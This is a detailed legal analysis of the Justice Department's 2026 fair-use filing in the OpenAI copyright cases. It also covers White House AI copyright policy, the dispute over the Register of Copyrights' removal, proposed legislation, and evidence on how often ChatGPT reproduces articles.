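The filing ends with the names of Associate Attorney General Woodward, Civil Division head Brett Shumate, and Michael Weisbuch, Woodward's senior counsel, who signed it. Sag says a filing from the Associate Attorney General's office does not feel routine, but admits he does not know what is normal.

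A deputy head of the Antitrust Division, the US Attorney in Manhattan and one of his assistants signed the 2009 statement. The 2026 filing lists nobody from the Manhattan office, which usually represents the government in Stein's court.

Fischer and Flynn report that the filing, unlike many statements of interest, has no signatures from career antitrust attorneys. This is weaker evidence of irregularity than it sounds, because the case is about copyright and the head of the Civil Division is named on the filing. Their absence matters more for the part that predicts how licensing costs would affect competition among AI developers, because the Antitrust Division has the expertise on that subject.

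More importantly, Fischer and Flynn report that the filing surprised both the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office. The Patent and Trademark Office advises the President on intellectual property policy through the Commerce Department. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, and Congress has charged it with advising federal agencies and the courts on copyright. Fischer and Flynn rely on unnamed sources. Both offices declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond.

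If that account is right, the Department filed the statement without consulting the two offices that know most about the subject. It was entitled to do that. Section 516 of Title 28 reserves litigation in which the government "is interested" to the Justice Department, unless another law provides otherwise. The Copyright Office, which published a different view of AI training in May 2025, ordinarily could not file its own statement in response. The filing is the government's official position in court, but it may not be the considered view of the government's copyright specialists.

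In 2009 the Department's authorities included congressional testimony by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2026 it called the Register's reasoning "threadbare" and noted that she is challenging her removal from office.

### Whether the judge owes the filing any deference

Besides criticising the Copyright Office's reasoning, the Department told Stein that the Register's understanding "does not warrant deference", citing the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Until then, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. *Loper Bright* ended that doctrine, so judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means, even if it is unclear and the agency has long experience with it.

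The Department is right that Stein does not have to defer to the Copyright Office, though he would not have had to before 2024 either. In *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2016), the Second Circuit considered a Copyright Office report on old sound recordings and declined to follow its reading of the statute because it found the reasoning unconvincing.

But if judges must decide for themselves what a statute means even when an agency administers it, they can hardly owe deference to the Department, which does not administer the statute at issue. The Supreme Court had also refused, long before *Loper Bright*, to defer to positions that government lawyers develop only for litigation. It did so in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), when courts routinely deferred to agencies under *Chevron*. In the filing, the Department does not ask the court to defer to its reading, which suggests that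 its lawyers understood this.

*Loper Bright* still lets judges learn from an agency's views. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight of those views depends on how carefully the agency studied the question, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether its position has been consistent. Judges can also consider the agency's expertise.

The Copyright Office has the better claim to care and expertise. It wrote its report after a public inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments, while the Department held no inquiry and apparently did not consult the specialists. The Department's record on consistency is mixed, as *Google v. Oracle* shows. The remaining factor is the quality of the Department's reasoning, which Stein can assess as he would a party's.

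The Supreme Court's decision in *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004) suggests treating the filing's two kinds of argument differently. A woman had sued Austria to recover Gustav Klimt paintings that the Nazis took from her family, and the US government filed an amicus brief interpreting the statute that governs suits against foreign states. The Court said the government's views on the statute's meaning were of considerable interest but merited no special deference. It added that the executive's judgment about the foreign policy consequences of a particular case might well deserve deference.

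Judge Stein therefore owes no extra deference to the Department's reading of the four fair use factors. He might give more weight to its assessment that AI matters to national security, since that is closer to the executive branch's work. But this would do little for OpenAI, because whether national security belongs in the fair use analysis at all is a question of copyright law for the judge to decide.

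### The publishers' answer

On 28 September the five groups of news publishers filed a joint response of 21 pages. They ask Stein to give the filing "no weight at all", according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). The book authors did not join it. PayAuthors summarises the publishers' reasons as follows:

1. The Department filed before the summary judgment motions, and so without seeing the parties' evidence.
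2. It did not engage with the Copyright Office's report, including what the Office wrote about copying from pirate sources.
3. It departed from the White House's own policy framework of March 2026, which encourages licensing.
4. The court has to decide fair use for itself, on the record.
5. Licences for AI training already exist, and the fees are small next to what developers spend.

The first and fourth points are strong. Fair use is a question of both law and fact, and the facts here include how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, whether it draws readers away from publishers, and what licences sell for. The Department took even its description of the technology from the publishers' allegations. It acknowledged that the inquiry "hinges on the specific facts" of each case, but argued for a broad result without any evidence from this case.

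The lack of a deadline counts against the Department here, because it could have waited until the parties filed their motions on 4 September, read the public versions and responded to them. It was much better informed in 2009, when it had discussed the settlement with the parties and its Antitrust Division was investigating it.

This objection does not apply to the Department's purely legal points, however. The meaning of the statute mainly determines whether competition from a text that copies no protected expression counts as market harm, so a judge can answer much of that question without reading chat logs. If Stein finds the Department's reasoning on such a point convincing, giving the filing "no weight at all" would go too far.

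The second point, that the Department ignored the Copyright Office's report, is overstated. The Department responded to the report in a long footnote about market harm. It did not address the Office's view of pirate sources, but its argument covered only training, not the collection of texts. The publishers can fairly object to that limited scope, which leaves out a difficult part of the case.

On the third point, the Department can cite the framework itself, which it quotes as saying that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". The White House did encourage Congress to consider ways for rights holders to license their works collectively, but according to the Department, it also suggested that such legislation should not settle when a licence is required. One can favour voluntary licensing and still hold that the law does not require it.

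### An early test in another court

Stein has not ruled, so there is no direct evidence yet of the filing's influence on him. Another defendant, Ross Intelligence, tried to use the filing while waiting for the Third Circuit to decide its appeal in the dispute over headnotes, the summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service.

Ross had already made the national security argument in March 2026, when it sent the judges a letter about Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross wrote that the government relies heavily on AI models, which need training data, and that finding fair use was therefore "paramount" to national security. The court heard oral argument on 11 June. In September Ross told the court about the Justice Department's new filing. Thomson Reuters answered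 that the filing did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

Ross lost on 29 September. Montgomery-Reeves does not mention the filing when she introduces the case or sets out its facts. She rejects Ross's claim that the appeal was about the future of AI legal technology, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". That will not encourage lawyers who hope to win by arguing that AI is important to the nation.

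The result does not mean that the court considered and rejected the Department's argument. The Department's filing was made in a different case, concerned language models that generate new text, and reached the Third Circuit about three months after oral argument. The court also "went out of its way" to say that Ross's was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

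Still, Ross had a good argument under the Department's reasoning that it had caused no market harm. The Department maintains that competition counts as market harm only when the output resembles the protected work, and Ross's users saw only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. Ross lost anyway, and the court put weight on its ambition to replace Westlaw. OpenAI will have to persuade Stein either that the Third Circuit was wrong about this or that ChatGPT's relationship to the Times differs from Ross's relationship to Westlaw.

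## The Trump administration's policy on AI and copyright

President Donald Trump said in July 2025 that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every text their models learn from. In March 2026, the White House wrote in a policy document that training is lawful but that the courts should decide the question. Less than six months later, the Justice Department asked a court to rule in OpenAI's favor on that question.

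Others in Washington disagree. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, published a more cautious analysis in May 2025 and is fighting Trump's attempt to remove her. In Congress, members of both parties have proposed bills that would require developers to get permission for training or disclose what they trained on.

### Orders, a plan and a speech

Most of the administration's policy documents on AI have little to do with copyright.

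| Date | Document | Position on copyright |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Executive order on American leadership in AI | None |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | None, though Trump discussed the subject at the launch |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order on a national AI framework | Federal AI legislation should ensure respect for copyright |
| 20 March 2026 | National Policy Framework | Training is lawful in the administration's view, but the courts should decide |
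| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on AI innovation and security | None in the passages the Justice Department quotes |

Trump signed the first order three days after taking office. The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the US Department of Justice quotes that line on the first page of its filing to explain the government's interest in the lawsuit. The Department also quotes passages on AI innovation and national security from the June 2026 order for the same purpose.

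The January order also called for an action plan, which the White House published that July. CCIA's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026), a paper from a trade association of technology companies, describes the plan and the December order as treating effective AI training as central to the country's economic and security goals. A government can want more AI training without taking a view on whether developers must pay for the text, though some readers find support for the developers in the plan. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the administration first stated its view of the copyright question in an official publication in March 2026.

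Trump had stated this position eight months earlier in a speech at the launch of the Action Plan. He said that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every book and article, that doing so was "not doable", and that China wasn't doing it. He compared a model to a person who learns from a book without owing anyone for the knowledge, though he accepted that copying or plagiarising an article was different.

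The speech contained early versions of the Department's arguments that training is separate from output and that licensing costs would help foreign rivals. But its comparison with a human reader leaves out the legal difficulty that a developer has to make copies to train a model, whereas a person can read a newspaper without copying it.

The technology industry wanted the administration to go further. *‘Progressive’ Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by most of the biggest technology platforms, had urged the administration to intervene in the copyright suits. The Department did so ten months later, but the request does not show that the industry's lobbying led to the intervention.

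### The Framework's recommendations

Trump's December 2025 order mainly targeted state AI laws. It also called for recommendations for a single federal standard, and the White House released the Framework in response. The Framework is a short, seven-part list of proposals to Congress, and its third part concerns intellectual property. The proposals have no legal force unless Congress enacts them.

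In the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration says it "believes" that training AI on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. It acknowledges arguments to the contrary and "therefore supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". It also asks Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision.

The White House also invited Congress to consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law. Competitors that agree on a price normally risk an antitrust suit, so the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis could not safely set a common fee for their archives. But the White House added that the legislation should not address "when or whether such licensing is required", so a developer that believed its training was fair use could still refuse to negotiate. The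 publishers' bargaining power would depend on how the courts ruled on fair use.

The White House said in general terms that creators and publishers deserve protection from AI-generated material that infringes their work. It proposed no new remedy for newspapers, which can already sue over infringing copies. It did propose a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, meaning AI-generated imitations of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. That law would do more for singers and actors than for publishers. Finally, the White House recommended that Congress keep watching the court decisions and consider whether creators need further protection.

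People on both sides liked parts of the policy. Edward Lee, a law professor whose work the Department later cited in its filing, wrote in *Trump's copyright deal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) that the White House was trying to "thread the needle". Lee considers training fair use but sees no conflict between fair use and licensing. He noted that Google won fair use rulings over its search engine and book scanning, and still set up a programme that pays news publishers.

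The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, welcomed the administration's acknowledgement that AI policy must respect intellectual property. *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*, an article on the Grammy Awards' website, calls the administration's deference to the courts a concession to creators. The concession was real because the White House could have asked Congress to declare training lawful, which would have ended much of the litigation.

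### Whether the filing follows the Framework

The Department relied on the Framework in its filing, quoting it to say that training by itself "does not violate copyright laws". In the Framework, the administration presents this as its belief and, in the same sentence, defers to the courts. The filing omits both qualifications, so a judge who read only the filing would think the White House had been more definite than it was.

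The filing is still consistent with the Framework in one important respect, because it leaves the question to Stein, who can ignore the Justice Department's advice. The White House addressed its warning about interference to Congress, which, unlike the Justice Department, can change the law that a judge has to apply.

Anyone who read the Framework in March could reasonably have expected the administration to stay out of the AI copyright cases. The Framework told Congress not to take "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question, but the Justice Department then submitted a filing meant to influence that resolution. The Department cites no later policy document that changes the White House's position on copyright.

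Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy director of the Patent and Trademark Office, makes a similar criticism in an article quoted by Copyhype (2026). She writes that the Department broke with the administration's "previously more balanced stance" and embraced an "extreme vision of fair use". She is right that the balance has gone, but the basic view that training is lawful was already in the Framework. The main change is that the government is pressing that view harder and has added a detailed legal theory.

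The Department wants Stein to leave any broader theory of market harm to elected representatives, while in the Framework the White House asks Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts. Publishers who want the broader theory would have to wait for the litigation to end and then persuade Congress, and developers could keep training without paying in the meantime. The administration can defend this order as sensible, since it did ask Congress to look for gaps later.

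### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training on 9 May 2025, after two earlier reports, one on digital replicas and one on whether AI-generated material can be copyrighted. After the September filing, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler still described a final version as only a possibility.

The Office concluded that many uses of copyrighted works in training were likely to be transformative, but that whether they were fair would depend on "what works were used, from what source, for what purpose", and on the developer's controls over outputs. The blogger Currier reproduces this conclusion from press coverage.

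According to Lowenstein Sandler's summary, the Office thought the results could vary widely. A university has a good case for fair use if it trains a model for noncommercial research and the model cannot reproduce the texts. A company is unlikely to succeed if it copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate unrestricted competing material, especially where it could reasonably have bought licences. OpenAI falls between these examples. It is a commercial developer and the authors accuse it of piracy, but it says it takes steps to prevent its models from reproducing the texts.

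The Copyright Office and the Justice Department agree more than the filing's tone suggests. Both say training can be transformative, and neither proposes a general duty to license. The Office thought voluntary licensing was developing and that collective arrangements might help if gaps remained. The White House proposed something similar ten months later.

The Copyright Office and the Justice Department disagree about what a court should examine when deciding whether AI training is fair use. Under the Office's approach, Judge Stein would consider where OpenAI got the articles and how well it controls ChatGPT's answers. The Department wants him to treat those questions separately from the training. The Office also accepted that a flood of competing AI-made works could count as market harm, but the Department rejects that view.

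### The attempt to remove Perlmutter

The President appoints the Librarian of Congress with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register to run the Copyright Office. Carla Hayden, then the Librarian, appointed Perlmutter in October 2020.

According to SCOTUSblog, Trump fired Hayden on 8 May 2025, the Office released its report on 9 May, and the administration told Perlmutter on 10 May that she was fired too. Because of the timing, many people have connected Perlmutter's removal with the report, but the report can't easily explain Hayden's dismissal, which came first.

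Trump named Todd Blanche, then the Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian, and another official took over as acting Register. Perlmutter sued. Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal district court in Washington refused to reinstate her on 28 May and again on 30 July, according to Publishers Weekly's *On Appeal, Copyright Chief Shira Perlmutter Keeps Her Job* (2025). On 10 September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit let her return to work during her appeal.

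The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The justices waited until they had decided two other cases about Trump's power to fire officials, then denied the request on 30 June 2026. Perlmutter kept her job, but the Court did not decide whether Trump had the power to fire her. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that its decision "is not a ruling on the merits".

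The case then returned to the D.C. Circuit. Perlmutter filed her brief there on 31 August, one day before the Department's filing in New York, according to Robertson's (2026) *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*. She asked the appeals court to overturn Kelly's refusal to protect her job. The government replied that she had no right to stay in office while she challenged her firing, as Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports. At the time of those briefs in the early autumn, she was still Register and the court had not decided the appeal.

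### Which branch the Copyright Office belongs to

The suit depends largely on whether the Library belongs to Congress or to the President. Its name and history suggest it belongs to Congress, which founded it for its own use and still relies on it for research. The Copyright Office also advises Congress. But the Office registers copyrights, writes regulations and houses a tribunal for small copyright claims too, which looks more like the work of an executive agency.

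The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the President fill certain vacant posts temporarily without Senate confirmation. Perlmutter argues that the Act doesn't cover the Library of Congress because the Library is part of the legislative branch. If she is right, Trump could not use the Act to make Blanche acting Librarian, and Blanche had no authority to dismiss her.

In its Supreme Court application, *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025), the government argued that earlier D.C. Circuit decisions had classified the Librarian and the Register as executive officers. The panel majority disagreed and compared Trump's action to a President "trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". Judge Justin Walker dissented, writing that Perlmutter "exercises executive power in a host of ways", according to PBS News' *Trump administration asks the Supreme Court to allow it to fire head*.

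Two Supreme Court rulings in June 2026 gave each side an argument. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Court expanded the President's power to remove officials. In *Trump v. Cook*, it protected a Federal Reserve governor from removal for the time being. Perlmutter relies on *Cook*, but the government says the ruling doesn't help her.

The law professor Blake Reid thinks *Slaughter* weakens the argument that the Register has little executive power. He points out in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (Reid, 2026) that the Court counted both rulemaking and in-house adjudication as executive functions, and the Copyright Office does both. Reid finds Perlmutter's argument about the Vacancies Act more persuasive. It depends only on what that statute covers, so a court could accept it without deciding how much control the Constitution gives the President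 over the Library.

Even if the Register wins, she might not stay in office for long. Reid notes that a new Librarian confirmed by the Senate could lawfully replace her at Trump's request. No statute protects her from that. A new Register could then revise the report on AI training before the Office issued a final version, or decide not to issue one.

Congress may settle the matter. In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote and sent it to the Senate. The bill would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and have the President appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in a Techdirt article that this would make the Office more political. The bill would give the President a more direct say in who runs the Office, although senators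 could reject a nominee.

The suit explains why the government can take different positions on copyright. Perlmutter wrote her report as head of an office that advises Congress, and the administration has not yet managed to replace her. The suit has no bearing on whether her analysis of fair use was correct.

### Proposals in Congress

Some of the strongest opposition to the administration's view comes from Republicans. In July 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, held a hearing on AI companies' "mass ingestion" of copyrighted works, a phrase from a letter in the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) record. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent.

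On 18 March 2026, two days before the White House released the Framework, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, published a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The music industry blog AI Musicpreneur reports that the draft explicitly states that unauthorised use of copyrighted works for AI training is not fair use. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and the law that shields websites from lawsuits over users' posts.

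Blackburn's proposal would put the publishers' main argument into the statute, which the White House asked Congress not to do. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, warned in S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026) that it might exempt existing models. New developers would then have to train on a small, unrepresentative set of older works, while companies that had already trained on everything kept their lead. Applying the rule to existing models as well would avoid part of that problem, but it would expose those companies to the liability the Department fears.

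Other bills would leave fair use unchanged but make it easier to find out what developers copied. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, sponsored the CLEAR Act on transparency about training data. The Copyright Alliance supports it, arguing that good records help owners and developers resolve disputes over infringement and fair use. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their works. Congressional Record's *Copyrights*, the official index of bills, lists a version before the House in 2026.

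These bills address a problem evident in the New York litigation, where the newspapers had to sue before they could search OpenAI's training data, and the two sides have fought over the searches for years. A small publisher could not afford such a lawsuit. With disclosure, it could learn whether it had a claim worth pursuing, though not whether the copying was lawful.

Congress and the White House agree most on digital replicas. In May 2026, members introduced matching House and Senate bills, H.R. 8915 and S. 4591, to protect people's rights in their voices and likenesses. A House bill from June, H.R. 9112, would go further by giving visual artists rights against imitation of their style, which copyright does not normally protect.

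Perlmutter still advises Congress on these questions. She testified before the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee on 12 May 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that senators were most interested in AI and in the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision on contributory infringement. She also explained why the Copyright Office has historically belonged to the legislative branch.

*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026* (Kim, 2026) describes a "great flurry" of copyright activity in Congress that month, before members left to campaign. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

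The change could help the disclosure bills. As the senior Democrat on the intellectual property subcommittee, Schiff is well placed to lead it. A bill requiring permission for training would be harder to enact, because Trump could veto it and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. A new law also might not help the Times against OpenAI, because courts normally presume that a statute applies only to future conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and OpenAI has already made the copies at issue.

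## Whether training can be judged apart from data collection and outputs

The Justice Department's reading of fair use law depends on the premise that courts judge each use separately. On that view, an article that ChatGPT reproduces today does not count against the copying OpenAI did years earlier to train the model. The department called the potential for harm from future outputs "simply not relevant" to whether the training was fair use. If Judge Stein rejects the premise, the publishers can cite paragraphs that ChatGPT reproduces, and the authors can cite pirated books, as arguments against the training itself.

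### The three uses in the Google Books case

The principle that different uses of the same work can be judged separately is not controversial. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court let people record television programmes at home to watch later, but it indicated that selling the recordings might be different. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, it wrote that a parody in an advertisement would get less leeway than a parody sold for its own sake. In *Warhol*, it ruled only on a single licence to a magazine.

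Those cases mostly compare different ways people might use the same work. The Department's best example of a court dividing up one company's project is *Authors Guild v. Google*, which binds Stein. Google had scanned more than 20 million books from major libraries. It let the public search the scans for books containing a word or phrase, and showed them snippets, a few lines of text around the search term. It also let each library download digital copies of the books it had supplied.

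The court approved all three uses, for different reasons. Search gave people information about books and revealed almost none of their text. Snippets showed protected text, so the court looked closely at Google's limits on them. Google displayed at most three snippets per search, each usually an eighth of a page, and it permanently hid one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. Even after prolonged effort, the authors' researchers could piece together no more than 16% of a book. Each library received digital copies only of books it already had, and had agreed to use the files lawfully.

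This is good support for treating training and outputs as separate uses. But the court judged the scans by the services they made possible, not as a use in their own right, and it considered how much text the public ended up seeing. Both points complicate the Department's argument.

### What *Bartz* decided about pirated books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much the Department left open by confining its argument to training.

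Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in federal court in San Francisco. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It stored the downloaded and scanned books in a central library that it planned to keep permanently, and trained its models on selections from it.

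In June 2025 Judge William Alsup analysed these acts separately. He held that copying books to train a language model was fair use. He did not consider outputs, because the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones. But he held that building a library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic could have paid for those books, and it kept them whether or not it ever trained on them.

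Anthropic faced a trial over its pirated library, whereas a developer that bought its books and then trained on them would have won outright. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. PPC Land describes this as the largest publicly reported figure for a copyright claim in the AI sector. The settlement sets no precedent, but it shows how much a developer can end up paying even after winning on training.

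The Department quotes Alsup on training several times but does not mention his piracy ruling. The omission matters because a copyright owner can get only one award of statutory damages per work. If Stein found that OpenAI had unlawfully downloaded a novel, the novel's author could claim the same award whether or not the later training was fair use. A win on training would still help OpenAI with works it had obtained lawfully and with future models.

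### The allegations about OpenAI's sources

The book authors accuse OpenAI of much the same conduct. According to the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded books in late 2018 from Library Genesis (LibGen), which the US Trade Representative lists as a notorious market for piracy. OpenAI downloaded more after Microsoft invested $1 billion in June 2019. The authors say OpenAI hid the source in its GPT-3 research paper by renaming two datasets, "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", as "Books1" and "Books2". They also say it deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, and that it has never deleted any other training dataset.

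OpenAI acknowledges in its motion against the authors, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from LibGen, but says it used no LibGen downloads for the later models in the case. It argues that downloading a book and training on it are "a single transformative use". The authors who sued Google had also argued that scanning was not transformative in itself, but the Second Circuit looked at Google's overall purpose. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* took the same approach to Meta's downloads from LibGen. OpenAI distinguishes *Bartz* by arguing that Anthropic wanted a general library, whereas OpenAI downloaded books only to train models.

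This defence is hard to reconcile with the filing, which treats collection as a separate stage that may raise "distinct questions of copyright law". The authors rely on the same principle from *Warhol* when they ask Stein to judge the downloads separately. The Department's method therefore helps the authors on piracy, although the Department supports OpenAI on training.

OpenAI can consistently argue that data collection should be judged together with training, but outputs should be judged separately. If it downloaded a book only to train a model, the download and the training share a purpose. Regurgitation doesn't serve that purpose, and OpenAI tries to prevent it. But the argument fails if OpenAI had other reasons for keeping the books. The authors say OpenAI did use them in other ways, although the public version of their motion omits most of the details.

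No binding decision settles the point. In the Google Books case, the books came from libraries, so the Second Circuit did not have to decide whether a good purpose excuses copying from a pirated source. The authors cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the same court refused to excuse an oil company's photocopying of journal articles merely because the company did research. But Texaco's scientists copied the articles to read them, which is the ordinary use of a journal. The authors' argument about the market is better: a developer that downloads a pirated book avoids buying a copy, whatever it does with the file afterwards. One lost sale per title is small, but courts also consider the harm if everyone did the same.

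Collection raises different problems in the news cases, where much of the text came from websites. The publishers object to OpenAI's use of Common Crawl, whose archives they say they never authorised. Some sites send the whole article to every visitor's browser and rely on code to hide it from people without a subscription. PPC Land explains that Common Crawl's scraper never runs that code, so it can capture paywalled articles.

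OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls. According to PayAuthors, it also says that its Common Crawl data was subject to the archive's own robots.txt policy. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have received paywalled articles from Common Crawl without getting around any paywall itself. The privacy consultant Alan Chapell argues in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) that evidence that OpenAI did so deliberately would be more damaging.

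### How often ChatGPT reproduces articles

A language model is most likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, such as the Gettysburg Address or, possibly, a news paragraph that hundreds of websites have quoted. OpenAI says it removes duplicates before training, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and screens answers against passages it found in tests to be at risk. The authors respond that the problem begins with training itself. The Authors Guild quotes an OpenAI presentation that described the training objective as making "models want to regurgitate" their training text.

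The evidence from real conversations favours OpenAI. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against the news publishers, reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or 1.2 per million. The publishers' experts ran their own analyses and, by OpenAI's account, found even lower rates.

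| Whose expert | Reported rate | Instances per million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| The Times and the Daily News plaintiffs | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 |

The rates are not strictly comparable. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half an instance, so its expert must have used a larger sample or counted individual answers instead of conversations. The publishers may also have searched only for their own articles.

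OpenAI gives the figure of 24 without stating how many matching words in a row count as "verbatim". A low threshold would catch chance matches such as "the council voted on Tuesday", which many unrelated articles might contain, while a high one would miss short but distinctive passages. OpenAI says the longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words, roughly one or two sentences. In the authors' case, OpenAI's expert counted near-verbatim passages as well and found 14 in the same 20 million conversations, the longest 122 words.

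Neither count is designed to capture detailed summaries, which can infringe if they take enough of a work's expression. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes the authors' claim over ChatGPT's summaries of their books and its outlines for sequels. Stein let that claim proceed, even though he had earlier found that summaries of news articles were not similar enough to infringe.

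The News Plaintiffs argue in their sanctions motion that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions distorted the sample. According to OpenAI's letter to the court (2025), the plaintiffs' expert had expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations to contain relevant material before the plaintiffs received the logs. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, though "relevant" is broader than "verbatim".

The publishers could at least search the sample themselves. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to run the search and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers, but the judges rejected the offer. The missing conversations would also have to be very different from the surviving ones to change the overall result. Even if the true rate were a hundred times OpenAI's figure, ChatGPT would reproduce an article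 in only about one conversation in 8,300.

OpenAI also says that the parties' experts identified 68 alleged regurgitations across 108 million conversations in their opening reports. The 108 million figure appears to combine the sample with the 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced its regurgitation filter. If so, regurgitation was rare even without the filter.

However, even a tiny rate can produce many copies. Wang noted that OpenAI retains "tens of billions" of consumer ChatGPT logs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. At OpenAI's rate, 10 billion conversations, to take an illustrative number, would contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions. Because the estimate comes from only 24 instances, the margin of error runs from roughly 8,000 to 18,000. That many reproductions could support many claims over particular outputs, but they are weak evidence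 that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to reproduce newspaper articles for users.

### What experts could force the models to reproduce

Both sides also tested whether prompts could make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI says its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. He then used prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content.

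Experts for the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings unavailable in the ordinary chatbot. They extracted text from less than 2.6% of those publishers' articles and, on average, less than 4.4% of each affected article, or under 44 words of a 1,000-word article. But if 2.6% of the Times's 6.03 million articles were affected, the total would be about 157,000. The models may therefore have memorised fragments of many articles, though ordinary users almost never see those fragments.

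OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% that researchers extracted in the Google case. The comparison favours OpenAI, but Google's figure was the most that anyone could assemble from a book, while OpenAI's is an average. Some works fared worse than the average suggests. In the authors' case, an expert who submitted more than 5.3 million prompts obtained a continuous passage of 1,899 words from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. That is only 0.6% of a very long novel, but many newspaper articles are no longer than that.

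### Sag's objection

The Department wants Stein to ignore all of this evidence when he rules on training. Matthew Sag, who agrees with most of the filing, thinks this is "a little bit too categorical". He accepts that training and output are legally distinct acts that a court should analyse separately, but argues that evidence about one can show something about the character and consequences of the other.

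Sag imagines a developer that trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels. The developer then releases a system that reliably produces new Harry Potter stories, which closely reproduce J.K. Rowling's characters, settings, plots and expression. Sag thinks it would be "extraordinarily artificial" to say that these stories reveal nothing about the copying behind them.

The example is persuasive because the developer could describe its training in the Department's own terms. It copied the novels so that a model could learn statistical patterns in written text, as every language model does. The stories show that the developer wanted Rowling's expression in particular. A court that refused to consider them would miss an obvious difference between this developer and one that trained a general model on billions of web pages.

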